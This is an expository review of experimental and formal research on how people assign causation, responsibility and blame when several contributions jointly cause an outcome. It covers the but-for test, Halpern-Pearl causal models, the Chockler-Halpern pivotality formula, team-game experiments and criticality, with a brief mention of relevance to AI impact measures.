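# How people judge causation and responsibility when several contributions produce one outcome, and what this implies for AI impact measures

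## Joint causes and the questions experimenters ask about them

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event, such as one person's death, and whatever brought it about. It differs from general causation, the subject of claims such as "smoking causes cancer". Actual causation is harder to judge when several contributions combined to produce the event, and people do not simply split the credit or blame equally. Psychologists study these judgments by experiment, while philosophers and computer scientists write formal definitions of cause and compare them with what people say. The results are also relevant to the design of impact measures in AI safety. An impact measure is a penalty, added to an AI agent's objective, for changing its surroundings more than its task requires, and its designer must decide how much of a jointly caused change to count against the agent.

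Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, begin with a real case. In May 2008 police surrounded the London house of a barrister who was drunk and suicidal and had fired a shotgun out of the window. After five hours he aimed the gun at the police, and they shot him dead. The post-mortem found three fatal wounds, to the brain, the heart and the liver, any one of which would have killed him without the others. (More than three officers fired that night; the paper's version has three marksmen, each of whom fired a fatal shot.)

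### The but-for test

The usual test for a cause, in law and in much of philosophy, is whether the outcome would have occurred without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Spellman and Kincannon (2001), in *The Relation between Counterfactual ("But for") and Causal Reasoning*, trace it through American legal codes and jury instructions. According to Sperino (2023), in *The Causation Canon*, the US Supreme Court now reads a but-for requirement into any statute that uses causal language, which it did not do before 2013.

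If the first marksman at the siege had not fired, the other two bullets would still have killed the barrister, so by this test the first shot did not cause his death. The same reasoning applies to the second and third shots. The test therefore implies that none of the shots caused his death, even though he died of three gunshot wounds.

One reply is to describe the outcome more precisely and say that, without the first shot, the barrister would not have died in exactly the way he did. Lagnado and colleagues reasonably reject this, because people at the inquest wanted to know why he died at all, not exactly how. Lay opinion seems to support their criticism of the test itself. In a survey reported in *Ordinary Causation*, Macleod found that alternative standards, which courts have rejected, come closer to ordinary usage and moral intuition.

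### Four arrangements of joint causes

In a conjunctive structure, the outcome occurs only if all the contributions occur. A human triangle of acrobats, for example, stands only if every acrobat holds position. In a disjunctive structure, any one contribution is enough, as in a quiz where a team scores if at least one member knows the answer.

Both have a simple mathematical form. Let L stand for lightning, M for a dropped match and F for a forest fire, each with the value 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both sources, the structure is conjunctive:

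F = min(L, M)

If the wood is dry and either source will do, it is disjunctive:

F = max(L, M)

The minimum is 1 only when both variables are 1, and the maximum is 1 when either is. Whether a structure is conjunctive or disjunctive also depends on the outcome being considered. The triangle stands only if all the acrobats hold, and it falls if any one of them slips, so the structure is conjunctive for success and disjunctive for failure. This reversal is easy to lose track of in experiments that ask about both wins and losses.

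Overdetermination and preemption depend on what actually happened, not only on the rule. In overdetermination, two or more contributions occur and each is sufficient, so none is needed. For instance, two members of the quiz team both write down the right answer. If only one of them had known it, the but-for test would have worked. In preemption, one contribution produces the outcome before another, which would have produced it anyway, can take effect. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, but Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. The but-for test fails here too, since Billy's rock would otherwise have shattered the bottle. But nearly everyone wants to call Suzy's throw the cause and leave Billy's out, whereas nothing distinguishes the contributions of the two quiz team members.

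### Causal models, and a repair

A causal model consists of variables and equations that set the values of some variables from others. Lagnado and colleagues build one for the siege. Each marksman fires if the barrister aims his gun (A) and the police command has issued the order to be prepared to shoot (P), so the equation for each shot is S = min(A, P). Any one shot is enough to cause the death, so the equation for the death is D = max(S1, S2, S3). The equals sign runs in one direction, from causes to effects, and Halpern (2018) compares it to an assignment in a computer program in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*.

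An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, replacing that variable's own equation and leaving every other equation unchanged. For example, stopping the first marksman means setting S1 to 0, which does not change the barrister's aim or the other two shots.

To evaluate a counterfactual, we start from the facts of the actual case, intervene to change a variable, and work out what follows. If we set S1 to 0, the death is still max(0, 1, 1) = 1. If we set either A or P to 0, nobody fires and the barrister lives. So in this model the barrister's aim and the police order each pass the but-for test, but no single bullet does.

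All of this depends on the choice of variables. Oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire in a model that has no variable for it. Halpern regards this as an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model better describes the world, which is often what disputes about causes are really about. It also makes experiments harder to interpret, because two participants who give different answers may share a notion of cause but have different models of the story in mind.

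Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl repaired the but-for test by loosening it. They count something as a cause if the outcome would depend on it under some permitted change to the other facts. If the second and third marksmen had held their fire, the death would have depended on the first shot, so the first shot was a cause. The same argument applies to the other two shots.

The difficulty now is to say which changes are "permitted". If any change were, Billy's throw would also count as a cause, because whether the bottle breaks depends on Billy when Suzy doesn't throw. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions of the restriction. The newest and simplest allows us to hold other facts fixed at their actual values but not to alter them. Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's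 throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. Removing Billy's throw does not save the bottle, whichever actual facts are held fixed.

This has a drawback in cases like the siege. The other marksmen did fire, so the newest version does not let us consider a scenario in which they hold back. The bullets therefore count as a cause only together, and each shot is just part of that cause. Halpern sees a benefit, because the definition now distinguishes the disjunctive fire from the conjunctive one, in which the lightning and the match are each a full cause.

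*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes a poisoning case where the result is harder to accept. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a whole one. Under Halpern's newest version, Jane is part of a cause of Bob's death if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, but not if Julie could have given nothing. Jane does the same thing in both cases, and it is hard to see why her role in the death should depend on options Julie never took.

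No definition has won general agreement, and Lagnado and colleagues concede that none may. They use the repaired test more modestly, as a source of hypotheses about ordinary judgment, and it is useful for this despite its flaws. It also helps with an apparent conflict in the psychology. Spellman and Kincannon concluded from experiments with several sufficient causes that counterfactual reasoning cannot be the basis of all causal judgments. Such cases count against the plain but-for question, but they leave open whether people ask the looser question of whether the outcome would have depended on a contribution if the others had been absent.

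### Cause, responsibility and blame

Experimenters could ask someone who reads about the siege four different questions: whether a shot was a cause of the death, how much of a cause it was, how responsible the marksman was, and how blameworthy the marksman was. The answers can differ, but published discussions fairly often switch between the questions.

It is natural to say that each shot was a cause, and the official causes of death were the three wounds. Asking how much of a cause each shot was introduces degrees, which matter even when the but-for test is easy to apply. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* points out that a forest fire needs both oxygen and lightning, yet people cite the lightning and are reluctant to cite the oxygen. Psychologists call this causal selection, and it depends a good deal on how unusual or improper an event was. In the siege, one person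 might call every shot a full cause, while another might feel that each was less of a cause because the other two were also sufficient.

Lagnado and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean causal responsibility. In the measure they start from, the more other facts would have to change before a contribution mattered, the less responsibility it gets. Each marksman gets one third, and the barrister himself gets the full 1. The inquest jury, by contrast, had to decide for each wound whether the shot was lawful, meaning necessary and reasonable in defense of oneself or someone else (Greenwood, 2010, *Questions the barrister inquest jury answered*). The jury decided that every shot was lawful, so the marksmen caused the death without being legally responsible for it.

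The jury also found the reverse, fault without causation. It criticized the police for giving too little weight to the barrister's alcoholism and said they should have considered letting his wife or a close friend talk to him. It decided that these failings had not contributed to his death, though his family and friends thought they had.

Blame also depends on what the agent knew. In an example of Halpern's, ten marksmen in a firing squad shoot at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets, the other nine hold blanks, and no marksman knows which is which. Only the marksman with the live bullets caused the death, so he has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame is defined as the responsibility an agent could expect to bear, given what the agent knew. The definition leaves out intentions, which matter a great deal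 to how people assign blame, so it can be only part of an account of their judgments.

### Stories, games and collisions

Experimenters have used three main kinds of material to ask people these questions. The oldest is the written vignette, a story a few sentences long. *Cause and Burn* discusses one in which a professor and an assistant both take pens, and nobody has a pen later when an important message needs writing. Participants say how far they agree that the professor "caused the problem". Vignettes are easy to produce and can include rules, motives and social roles. But they also omit details, which readers fill in differently, and "caused the problem" can sound like an accusation.

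Team games fill most of the gaps by stating the rule that turns individual performances into a team result. Gerstenberg and Lagnado had each participant play with three hypothetical teammates, estimating the number of triangles in a complicated figure against the clock. The rule for turning individual errors into a team win or loss varied between groups of participants, who then rated each player's responsibility from 0 to 10. Later experiments used a game in which a player must click a certain number of times on a dot that jumps after every click. The players all want the same thing and know the same things, so differences in motive or foresight cannot explain the ratings. However, these games measure judgments of responsibility, and separate evidence is needed to show whether the same patterns hold for the word "cause".

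Animated collisions remove the social side of causal judgment, since nobody blames a moving object for where it goes. Participants watch a clip and have to work out what would have happened otherwise, so an experimenter can keep the visible events the same and change only that alternative. Gerstenberg et al. did this with pairs of clips in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment*, and participants' causal judgments differed greatly within the pairs. This is strong evidence that people consider more than what they see happen, at least for physical events.

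The answer format also matters. Lagnado and colleagues showed 40 online participants four team results at a time, each with its own slider from "not at all" to "very much". Participants rated only one player, called A, so they never had to divide a fixed amount of responsibility among teammates. But seeing four results on one screen encourages comparison, and the same person might distinguish less between results shown one at a time.

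When someone rates an event's causal strength near the middle of a slider, they may mean that it was a weak cause or that they can't tell. *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* (2022) reanalyzed data from four studies and found that most answers on continuous scales were categorical, with some gradation in between, so an average of 50 can come from people who mostly answered near 0 or 100. In a new experiment, participants gave more middling ratings when they were unsure. But uncertainty did not fully explain the ratings, because in a second experiment normality, causal structure and the number of candidate causes still affected them after accounting for confidence.

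The endpoints of a rating scale also affect causal ratings. In the experiments of *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, participants saw evidence that a supposed cause made no difference to how often an outcome occurred. Those whose scale started at zero gave higher causal ratings than those whose scale also included negative values. The task concerned general causation, so it is only indirect evidence about single events, but it is a reason to trust differences between conditions on the same scale more than how high any one rating is.

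Experimenters can ask participants to choose between words instead of giving a numerical rating, but the answers then depend partly on how participants use those words. Beller and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Causation, Meaning, and Communication*, model how people choose among "caused", "enabled", "affected" and "made no difference". Their model first computes the ways an event mattered to the outcome, then applies pragmatic inference, which is reasoning about which word suits the context. A participant may therefore choose "enabled" over "caused" because they expect "caused" to mislead a listener, not because they think the event mattered less.

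## Pivotality: how close a contribution came to making the difference

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose the measure that gives each marksman at the siege one third of the responsibility. They start from the loosened but-for test, which only separates causes from non-causes, and add degrees of responsibility by counting how many other facts would have to change before the outcome depended on a contribution.

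A contribution is pivotal if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. Let N be the smallest number of other changes that would make it pivotal. Its degree of responsibility is then

1 / (N + 1)

A contribution that is already pivotal has N = 0 and gets 1. Anything that is not a cause gets 0.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is pivotal, because the other candidate would have won if any one of those voters had switched, so each of the six gets 1. If the result is 11–0, no single vote is pivotal. Five of the other ten voters would have to switch, leaving those ten split 5–5, before a given vote became pivotal, so N is 5 and each voter gets 1/6. For each marksman, N is 2, because the other two would have to hold their fire before his shot decided whether the barrister lived, so each marksman gets 1/3.

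Responsibility falls steeply at first and then levels off. The first change halves it, while going from five changes to six lowers it only from 1/6 to 1/7.

The formula does not divide responsibility among the contributors. The marksmen's degrees of responsibility happen to add up to 1, but those of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election add up to 6, and those of the eleven voters in the 11–0 election add up to 11/6. Lagnado and colleagues point out that this fits some legal practice, since courts do not shorten a murderer's sentence merely because there were other murderers.

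But the formula can also conflict with the law. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same moment and either would have shattered it. The formula assigns each child a responsibility of 1/2. Under a standard principle of American tort law, however, a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Chockler and Halpern note that if the bottle was worth $100 and Billy is broke, the owner could recover the full $100 from Suzy.

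### Wins and losses in a team of four

The formula makes opposite predictions for disjunctive and conjunctive teams. Take four players who each succeed or fail at a separate task. In a disjunctive team, one success is enough to win. A successful player would be pivotal only if every other successful player had failed, so each extra success dilutes the credit. If the team loses, all four players failed, and each was pivotal because any one of them could have won it alone. In a conjunctive team, which needs all four successes, each extra failure dilutes the blame for a loss, and every player is pivotal in a win.

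| Players who succeeded | One success is enough | All four must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Win: 1/4 for each player | Win: 1 for each player |
| 3 | Win: 1/3 for each who succeeded | Loss: 1 for the player who failed |
| 2 | Win: 1/2 for each who succeeded | Loss: 1/2 for each who failed |
| 1 | Win: 1 for the player who succeeded | Loss: 1/3 for each who failed |
| 0 | Loss: 1 for each player | Loss: 1/4 for each player |

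Players whose own result was the opposite of the team's get 0. The bottom row is the hardest to believe, because it implies that a player in a team where everybody failed deserves four times as much blame if one success would have been enough. Later experiments went against this, apparently because people also consider criticality, which is how important a player seems before anyone acts.

### The triangle game

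*Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010) reports the first experimental test of the formula, which used the triangle-counting game described earlier. Each of the 69 participants played ten rounds. In each round they saw the figure for 12 seconds, and learned the correct answer and the team's result before rating the players.

Under the first of three team rules, the Sum rule, the team won if the four players' errors added up to 6 or less. Under the Max rule, only the largest error counted, so the team won if every player was within 2 of the answer (conjunctive) and lost if any player was not (disjunctive). Under the Min rule, only the smallest error counted, and the team won if any player had the exact answer (disjunctive) and lost if none did (conjunctive).

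Gerstenberg and Lagnado compared the formula with two simpler models. The matching model is based only on the size of a player's own error. The other applies the plain but-for test, so pivotal players get full responsibility and everyone else gets none.

Suppose John's answer is off by 4, Toby's by 3, Mark's by 2 and Kathy's by 1 in a round under the Max rule. The team loses because John and Toby both exceeded the limit, and it would still have lost if only one of them had done better. The matching model gives the players 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the ten-point scale. The but-for test gives all of them 0, even though someone must be responsible for the loss. The formula gives John and Toby 5 each and the others 0.

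The researchers correlated each participant's ratings with each model's predictions. The median correlation was 0.61 for the formula, 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for the matching model. The formula fitted best for 52 of the 69 participants, the matching model for 17 and the but-for test for none.

Lagnado and colleagues later plotted some of the same ratings against N. Credit for wins under the Min rule and blame for losses under the Max rule both fell as N rose from 0 to 2. But *Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) points out that responsibility did not drop to zero when two players had each done enough to settle the result. This is the clearest evidence from the game against the plain but-for test.

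The ratings also depended on how badly a player did, which the formula ignores. Under the Max rule, errors of 3 and 4 both break the limit, but participants blamed a player more for an error of 4. When nobody had the exact answer under the Min rule, all four players were pivotal and should have received full blame under the formula, but players with larger errors received more. Larger errors also reduced the credit for wins, even when they made no difference to the result.

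Lagnado and colleagues suggest also counting the changes that would stop a pivotal player from being pivotal. If A is off by 1 and B by 5 in a round lost under the Min rule, A was one point away from winning it for the team and B was five points away. They found some support for this suggestion in a later experiment. Participants gave a pivotal player more credit for a win if three teammates' results, rather than one, would have had to change before that player stopped being pivotal (84 against 72 on a 100-point scale).

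A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that a wildly wrong answer suggests the player is careless or bad at the game, and participants may have included that in their ratings. Other work makes this plausible. In *Blame the Skilled*, Gerstenberg, Ejova and Lagnado had participants judge the players in a darts game and found that both performance and skill level affected the ratings. *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that includes both what an action shows about someone's character and the causal role it played.

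### Is it just dilution?

The triangle game could not rule out a much simpler account. In research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies, "diffusion of responsibility" means that people feel less responsible when others who could also help are present. Applied to teams, this means that contributors share a fixed amount of responsibility equally. Under the Min rule, two players with the right answer would get half each and three would get a third each, which are exactly the numbers the formula gives.

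(The name is slightly confusing, because *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses "diffusion of responsibility" for what Chockler and Halpern's own formula tries to capture. Here it means only the fixed-sum account.)

The two accounts give opposite rankings for the winning voters in a 3–0 and a 6–5 committee vote. If the winners share a fixed amount of responsibility, each gets 1/3 in the 3–0 vote and 1/6 in the 6–5 vote. Under the formula, each winner gets 1/2 in the 3–0 vote, because one other person would have to switch before that winner's vote mattered, and 1 in the 6–5 vote, because no one else would have to switch.

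The formula doesn't entirely match intuition, though. It gives a winning voter full responsibility in both a 1–0 vote and a 100–99 vote, but Chockler and Halpern concede that the voter in the larger election may feel less responsible, since 99 other people voted the same way. They mention work on a definition that would distinguish the two cases using the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players.

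Another possible explanation is that people judge how hard the task was by how many players failed. If three of four players fail, the task was probably hard, so none of them deserves much blame. This explanation also predicts that blame falls as the number of failures rises, but without depending on the team rule. Because all the players in the triangle game had the same role, the results could not distinguish between any of these explanations.

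### Substitutes and complements

Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, solved the problem by giving players different roles. In their first challenge, the team wins if C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does too. Writing 1 for success and 0 for failure, the rule is

win = min(max(A, B), C, D)

A and B are substitutes, because the team needs only one of them to succeed. A and C are complements, because A's success is useless unless C also succeeds. D's main role in the experiment is to fail, which lets the researchers vary B's and C's results without making A pivotal.

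Now suppose the team lost. If all four players failed, C and D would both have to succeed for A's result to matter, so N is 2 and A's blame is 1/3. If only B succeeded, B would also have to fail, so N is 3 and A's blame is 1/4. If only C succeeded, only D's result would have to change, so N is 1 and A's blame is 1/2. Under the fixed-sum account, A's blame is the same whether B or C succeeded, because three players share the blame in both cases.

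In the first experiment, 83 education students in Jerusalem read about four chefs on a cooking show. Two chefs made starters, one made the main dish and one made the dessert. The team needed a good main dish, a good dessert and at least one good starter. The second experiment presented the same structure to 61 psychology students in London as a dot-clicking game. The table shows the average blame for A.

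| Who succeeded | Fixed-sum share | 1/(N + 1) | Experiment 1 (seven-point scale) | Experiment 2 (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| Only B | 1/3 | 1/4 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| Only C | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 1/2 | 1 | Not tested | 6.95 |

B's success lowered A's blame. The fixed-sum account predicts the opposite, because B's success left fewer people to share the blame. The difficulty explanation doesn't account for the result either, because one success out of four is the same evidence about difficulty whether B or C succeeded.

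The formula also wrongly predicted that C's success alone would raise A's blame from 1/3 to 1/2. The small differences in the table were not statistically significant in either experiment. A's blame rose only when C and D both succeeded, which made A pivotal.

A third experiment, with 40 American participants recruited online, changed the challenge so that the team needed D to succeed, together with either C alone or both A and B. This made B a complement of A, and C a substitute for A. On a scale from 0 to 20, A's blame was 13.00 when everyone failed, 8.13 when only C succeeded and 12.08 when only B did. Although the roles had changed, A's blame again fell when the substitute succeeded, and again did not increase when a complement did.

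A cruder rule would explain much of this: people blame a player less if someone else has done that player's part of the job. It would even explain why a complement's success made no difference. But it would not explain why A's blame rose in the second experiment when C and D both succeeded, because A's part was still undone, as it was when everyone failed. Participants seem to have cared whether A could have changed the result, though their judgments were perhaps less precise than the formula requires.

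### More than one way to matter

The formula also failed to predict who got the most blame within a losing team. When everyone failed in the first challenge, N was 2 for every player, because A would be pivotal only if C and D succeeded, and C only if D and either A or B succeeded. The formula therefore predicts equal blame for all four, but in both experiments participants blamed C and D more than A and B. When only C succeeded, they blamed D more than A (7.07 versus 6.00 in the second experiment), although N was 1 for both.

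Zultan and colleagues explain this by the number of ways a player could have become pivotal. Suppose a salsa team can compete only if Alice turns up with at least one of her three partners, and nobody turns up. One change would make any of the four pivotal, so the original formula gives each of them 1/2. But Alice seems more to blame, because her presence would have mattered if any of the three partners had come, whereas each partner's would have mattered only if Alice had come.

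Their multiple-paths model makes this precise. A path is a set of changes that would make the player pivotal, and it counts only if all of its changes are necessary. If the paths have lengths n₁, n₂, …, nₖ, the model combines them into a single number,

N = 1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/nₖ)

and puts that number into 1/(N + 1) as before. (The same equation gives the total resistance of electrical resistors connected in parallel.) If the player is already pivotal, N is still 0. With only one path the model gives the same answer as the original formula, and every further path lowers N. Alice has three paths of length 1, so N is 1/3 and she gets 3/4, while each partner still gets 1/2.

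In the first challenge, C has two paths of length 2, one through D and A and the other through D and B. Changing A, B and D together would also make C pivotal, but one of those changes is unnecessary, so this does not count as a third path. N is then 1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1, so C gets 1/2, as does D. A and B have one path each and stay at 1/3, so the order of the values matches the order of the ratings.

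Zultan and colleagues devised the model to explain those ratings, so the third experiment served as a new test. When everyone fails in that challenge, D can become pivotal through C's success alone, or through the joint success of A and B. D therefore has N = 1/(1/1 + 1/2) = 2/3 and a responsibility of 0.6. The new model assigns 1/2 to C and 1/3 each to A and B, while the original formula assigns 1/2 to both C and D. Participants gave D 19.25, C 15.35, B 13.35 and A 13.00, so they held D more responsible than C, as the new model predicts.

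Other details fit less well. B's success should have raised D's blame slightly, but D's blame did not change, possibly because it was already above 19 out of 20. B's success also lowered C's blame from 15.35 to 11.87, which none of the models predicts. The idea that more routes to pivotality mean more blame has reasonable support, but the exact equation has very little. D's extra blame may instead reflect that D was indispensable from the start. Lagnado and colleagues later incorporated the multiple-paths idea into an account based on criticality.

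In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum (2015) returned to committees, constructing 170 situations that varied in committee size, the number of votes required, the members' parties and the pattern of votes. Participants held a voter more responsible the closer the voter was to being pivotal, so the main finding is not limited to the triangle and dot-clicking tasks. Participants also held people more responsible for unexpected votes, such as a vote against their own party. Counting the changes needed to make a vote pivotal does not explain that effect.

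### What counts as one change?

Calculating N requires choosing the variables and deciding what counts as a single change. The rules of the game determined both in the team experiments, but ordinary cases have no such rules. Different choices can then give quite different values of N.

Suppose again that Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's. In a model that includes only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy's throw becomes pivotal if Billy doesn't throw, so N is 1 and she gets 1/2. Chockler and Halpern also consider a more detailed model with variables for whose rock hits. If we again hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit, Suzy's throw is pivotal without any changes, and she gets 1. But this means imagining that if Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's accurate throw would still have missed, with nothing in its way. If we rule that out as unreasonable, Suzy goes back to 1/2, even though the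 throws are the same in each case.

In a similar example from Halpern, one voter controls a bloc of eight votes, another controls a bloc of three, and both support the winner. If blocs can't be split, the large voter decides the election alone and gets a responsibility of 1, while the small voter is not a cause and gets 0. If blocs can be split, the large voter could have divided the eight votes 4–4, which would have let the small voter decide. That is one change, so the small voter's responsibility is now 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if the small voter had one vote and the large voter had a thousand, which is hard to accept.

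The triangle game has the same problem. Suppose A and B are the only players over the limit under the Max rule. A is off by 3, and B is off by either 3 or 5. If bringing B within the limit counts as one change, A gets 1/2 in both cases. If each point of error counts as a change, B needs one change in the first case and three in the second, so A gets 1/2 and then 1/4. Lagnado and colleagues raise this example and think the choice of unit may also affect people's intuitive judgments.

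Halpern calls the definition naive and lists some alternatives. Responsibility could halve with each change needed to make someone pivotal, which would reduce a voter's share in the 11–0 election from 1/6 to 1/32. Responsibility could also depend on how many different changes would make someone pivotal. Three of the eight ways the large voter could have voted differently would let the small voter decide, so the small voter would get 3/8. A third option is to weight the variables so that changing a large bloc counts for more than changing a small one, but this requires somebody to choose the weights.

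Weights also fail to help in a case where they seem most natural. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They assign each person a responsibility of 1/2 and propose weights to give the first person more. But under their own definition each person should get 1, because the porch would have held if either load had been missing. Their weighted formula also gives each person 1, because it weighs only the other changes needed to make a contribution pivotal, and here none are needed.

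Halpern's defense of model-dependence applies here too, and Lagnado and colleagues suspect that people are good at building models that favor their own side of a dispute. But this dependence limits what the formula can predict outside a game with stated rules. Researchers would need to find out which model each person has in mind before asking for a rating. If they chose the model after seeing the ratings, they could make the formula fit many different answers.

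## Criticality and replaceability: what depended on the person beforehand

Suppose a man attacks a stranger in the street, and the only bystander could stop him but does nothing. The bystander is pivotal, because stepping in would have saved the victim. If there are ten bystanders, any one of whom could stop the attack alone, and none of them moves, each is pivotal for the same reason. The formula 1/(N + 1) therefore gives every bystander full responsibility in both cases. Yet people feel less responsible in a crowd, and Lagnado and colleagues think observers likewise hold a lone bystander more responsible than each of the ten.

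The proposed explanation is criticality, which is how important a person seems before anyone has acted. A bystander in a group of ten is less critical than a lone bystander because any of the other nine could help instead. But people in larger groups are not always less critical. If it takes three people to stop three attackers and exactly three are present, each of them is indispensable.

Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, describe a real case of high pivotality and low criticality. In a 2012 Kentucky council election, Bobby McDonald and his opponent tied with 669 votes each. McDonald's wife, Katie, had not voted. She woke about ten minutes before the polls closed and asked whether she should run over, but he told her he didn't think one vote would matter. Her vote would have won him the seat, but neither of them had expected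 it to be critical. He said he didn't blame her, although low criticality may not be the whole reason, since she was also working extra hours, studying and raising three children.

### Two ways to calculate criticality

One way to put a number on criticality is to work out how likely a person's contribution is to turn out pivotal. Lagnado and colleagues took this measure, expected pivotality, from research on public goods games. In these games, each member of a group decides whether to pay into a common fund, and everyone benefits if enough of them do. Suppose k of the n members must pay, and each pays with probability p. One member's payment is pivotal if exactly k − 1 of the others pay, which has the probability

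C(n − 1, k − 1) × pᵏ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 people from the other n − 1. If four of six members must pay and each pays with probability 0.6, a member's criticality is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or about 0.35.

The researchers compared this with a simple heuristic that gives a criticality of 1 to anyone whose success the team needs and divides criticality equally among substitutes.

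Suppose a team of three wins if A succeeds and so does at least one of B and C, and each player has a 50% chance of success. A is pivotal unless B and C both fail, so A's expected pivotality is 3/4. B is pivotal only if A succeeds and C fails, so B's is 1/4, and C's is the same. The heuristic assigns 1 to A and 1/2 each to B and C, so both models rank A first.

Expected pivotality and the heuristic give different results when the rule changes. If all three players must succeed, A is pivotal when B and C both succeed, which has a probability of 1/4. If one success is enough, A is pivotal when B and C both fail, which also has a probability of 1/4. Expected pivotality therefore makes A equally critical in both teams. The heuristic gives A 1 when everyone must succeed and 1/3 when one success is enough, which seems much closer to what people mean by "critical".

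In the first part of the 2013 experiment described earlier, before seeing any results, the 40 participants rated how critical player A was in eight teams of two or four players. Their average ratings correlated more strongly with the heuristic's values (0.97) than with expected pivotality (0.62).

### Criticality and pivotality in the same judgment

The same participants then saw team results and rated A's responsibility for them. Some results tested the formula's oddest prediction, that when everyone fails, each player deserves more blame if one success would have been enough. Participants instead held A more responsible in the team that needed all four players to succeed. Criticality can explain this, because A was indispensable in that team but had three substitutes in the other.

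Ratings were still higher when A was closer to being pivotal. In four results where the team could never have won without A, the average rating out of 100 was 48 when A was two changes away from being pivotal, 58 when A was one change away, and 82 and 90 in the two results where A was already pivotal.

Criticality also mattered when pivotality stayed the same. When A was two changes away, the average was 31 if A had a substitute and 54 if A was indispensable. When A was one change away, it was 25 if A had two substitutes and 66 if A was indispensable.

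Lagnado and colleagues combined the two factors in a weighted sum,

responsibility = a + w × criticality + (1 − w) × pivotality

where a is a constant and w is the weight on criticality. Its predictions correlated at 0.90 with the ratings, compared with 0.77 for 1/(N + 1) alone and 0.67 for the heuristic alone. This is good evidence that both factors matter, but weaker evidence for the exact equation. Using the plain but-for test in place of 1/(N + 1) lowered the correlation only to 0.89, so the case for the graded formula rests on details such as the rise from 48 to 58. The researchers also let w vary from one set of results to another when they compared patterns of ratings with the model, and they don't explain when people should give criticality more weight.

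### Critical for winning

Expected pivotality counts a player's chance of making the difference to a loss as well as to a win. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023), in *Making a positive difference*, considered whether people count only one of the two. Their credit model is the probability that a player was pivotal, given that the team won. Their blame model is the probability that a player was pivotal, given that the team lost. Expected pivotality is the average of credit and blame, weighted by the chances of a win and a loss. A fourth model, necessity, compares the team's chances with and without the player's success:

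necessity = 1 − P(win if the player fails) / P(win if the player succeeds)

The table shows the results of these models and the heuristic for four teams of three, again with a 50% chance of success for each player.

| The team wins if | Player | Heuristic | Necessity | Credit | Blame | Expected pivotality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one succeeds | Each | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/7 | 1 | 1/4 |
| All three succeed | Each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/7 | 1/4 |
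| A succeeds, and B or C | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| | B or C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| A succeeds, or both B and C | A | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/5 | 1 | 3/4 |
| | B or C | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

In the first team, for example, seven of the eight possible combinations of success and failure are wins, and A is pivotal in only one of them, where B and C both fail. A's credit is therefore 1/7. The credit model also applies to the bystanders. If each has a 50% chance of helping, a lone bystander gets a credit of 1 and each of four gets 1/15.

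In a reanalysis of the 2013 criticality ratings, the heuristic, necessity and credit models each reached a correlation of 0.97, while the blame model reached only 0.10. The last team in the table distinguishes the heuristic from the necessity and credit models, because only the heuristic makes A and B equally critical. In a new experiment, 40 participants rated A and B in a quiz show with these four rules, on a scale from 0 to 20. For the last team, they gave A 17.18 and B 12.00 on average, which counts against the heuristic. But participants varied considerably. Only 24 of the 40 rated A above B, and 17 were best fit by a model that gives every player in every team the same rating.

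The credit and necessity models made almost identical predictions for the quiz show, so the next experiment varied the players' skill. Seventy students saw how often each player had succeeded in ten practice rounds of the dot-clicking game, then rated each player's criticality from 0 to 10. Suppose the team needs A and at least one of B and C, and that A succeeded in seven practice rounds and B in three. The credit model gives C a criticality of 0.19 if C succeeded in one round and 0.68 if C succeeded in nine, because a more skilled C is more likely to be the player whose success decides the win. The necessity model gives C 0.70 in both cases, since it compares C's success with C's failure regardless of how likely each is.

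Among players who had substitutes, participants rated the more skilled ones as more critical, as the credit model predicts. The credit model's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the average ratings, compared with 0.77 for the necessity model. The credit model best fitted the ratings of 50 of the 70 students, while the necessity model best fitted those of 3.

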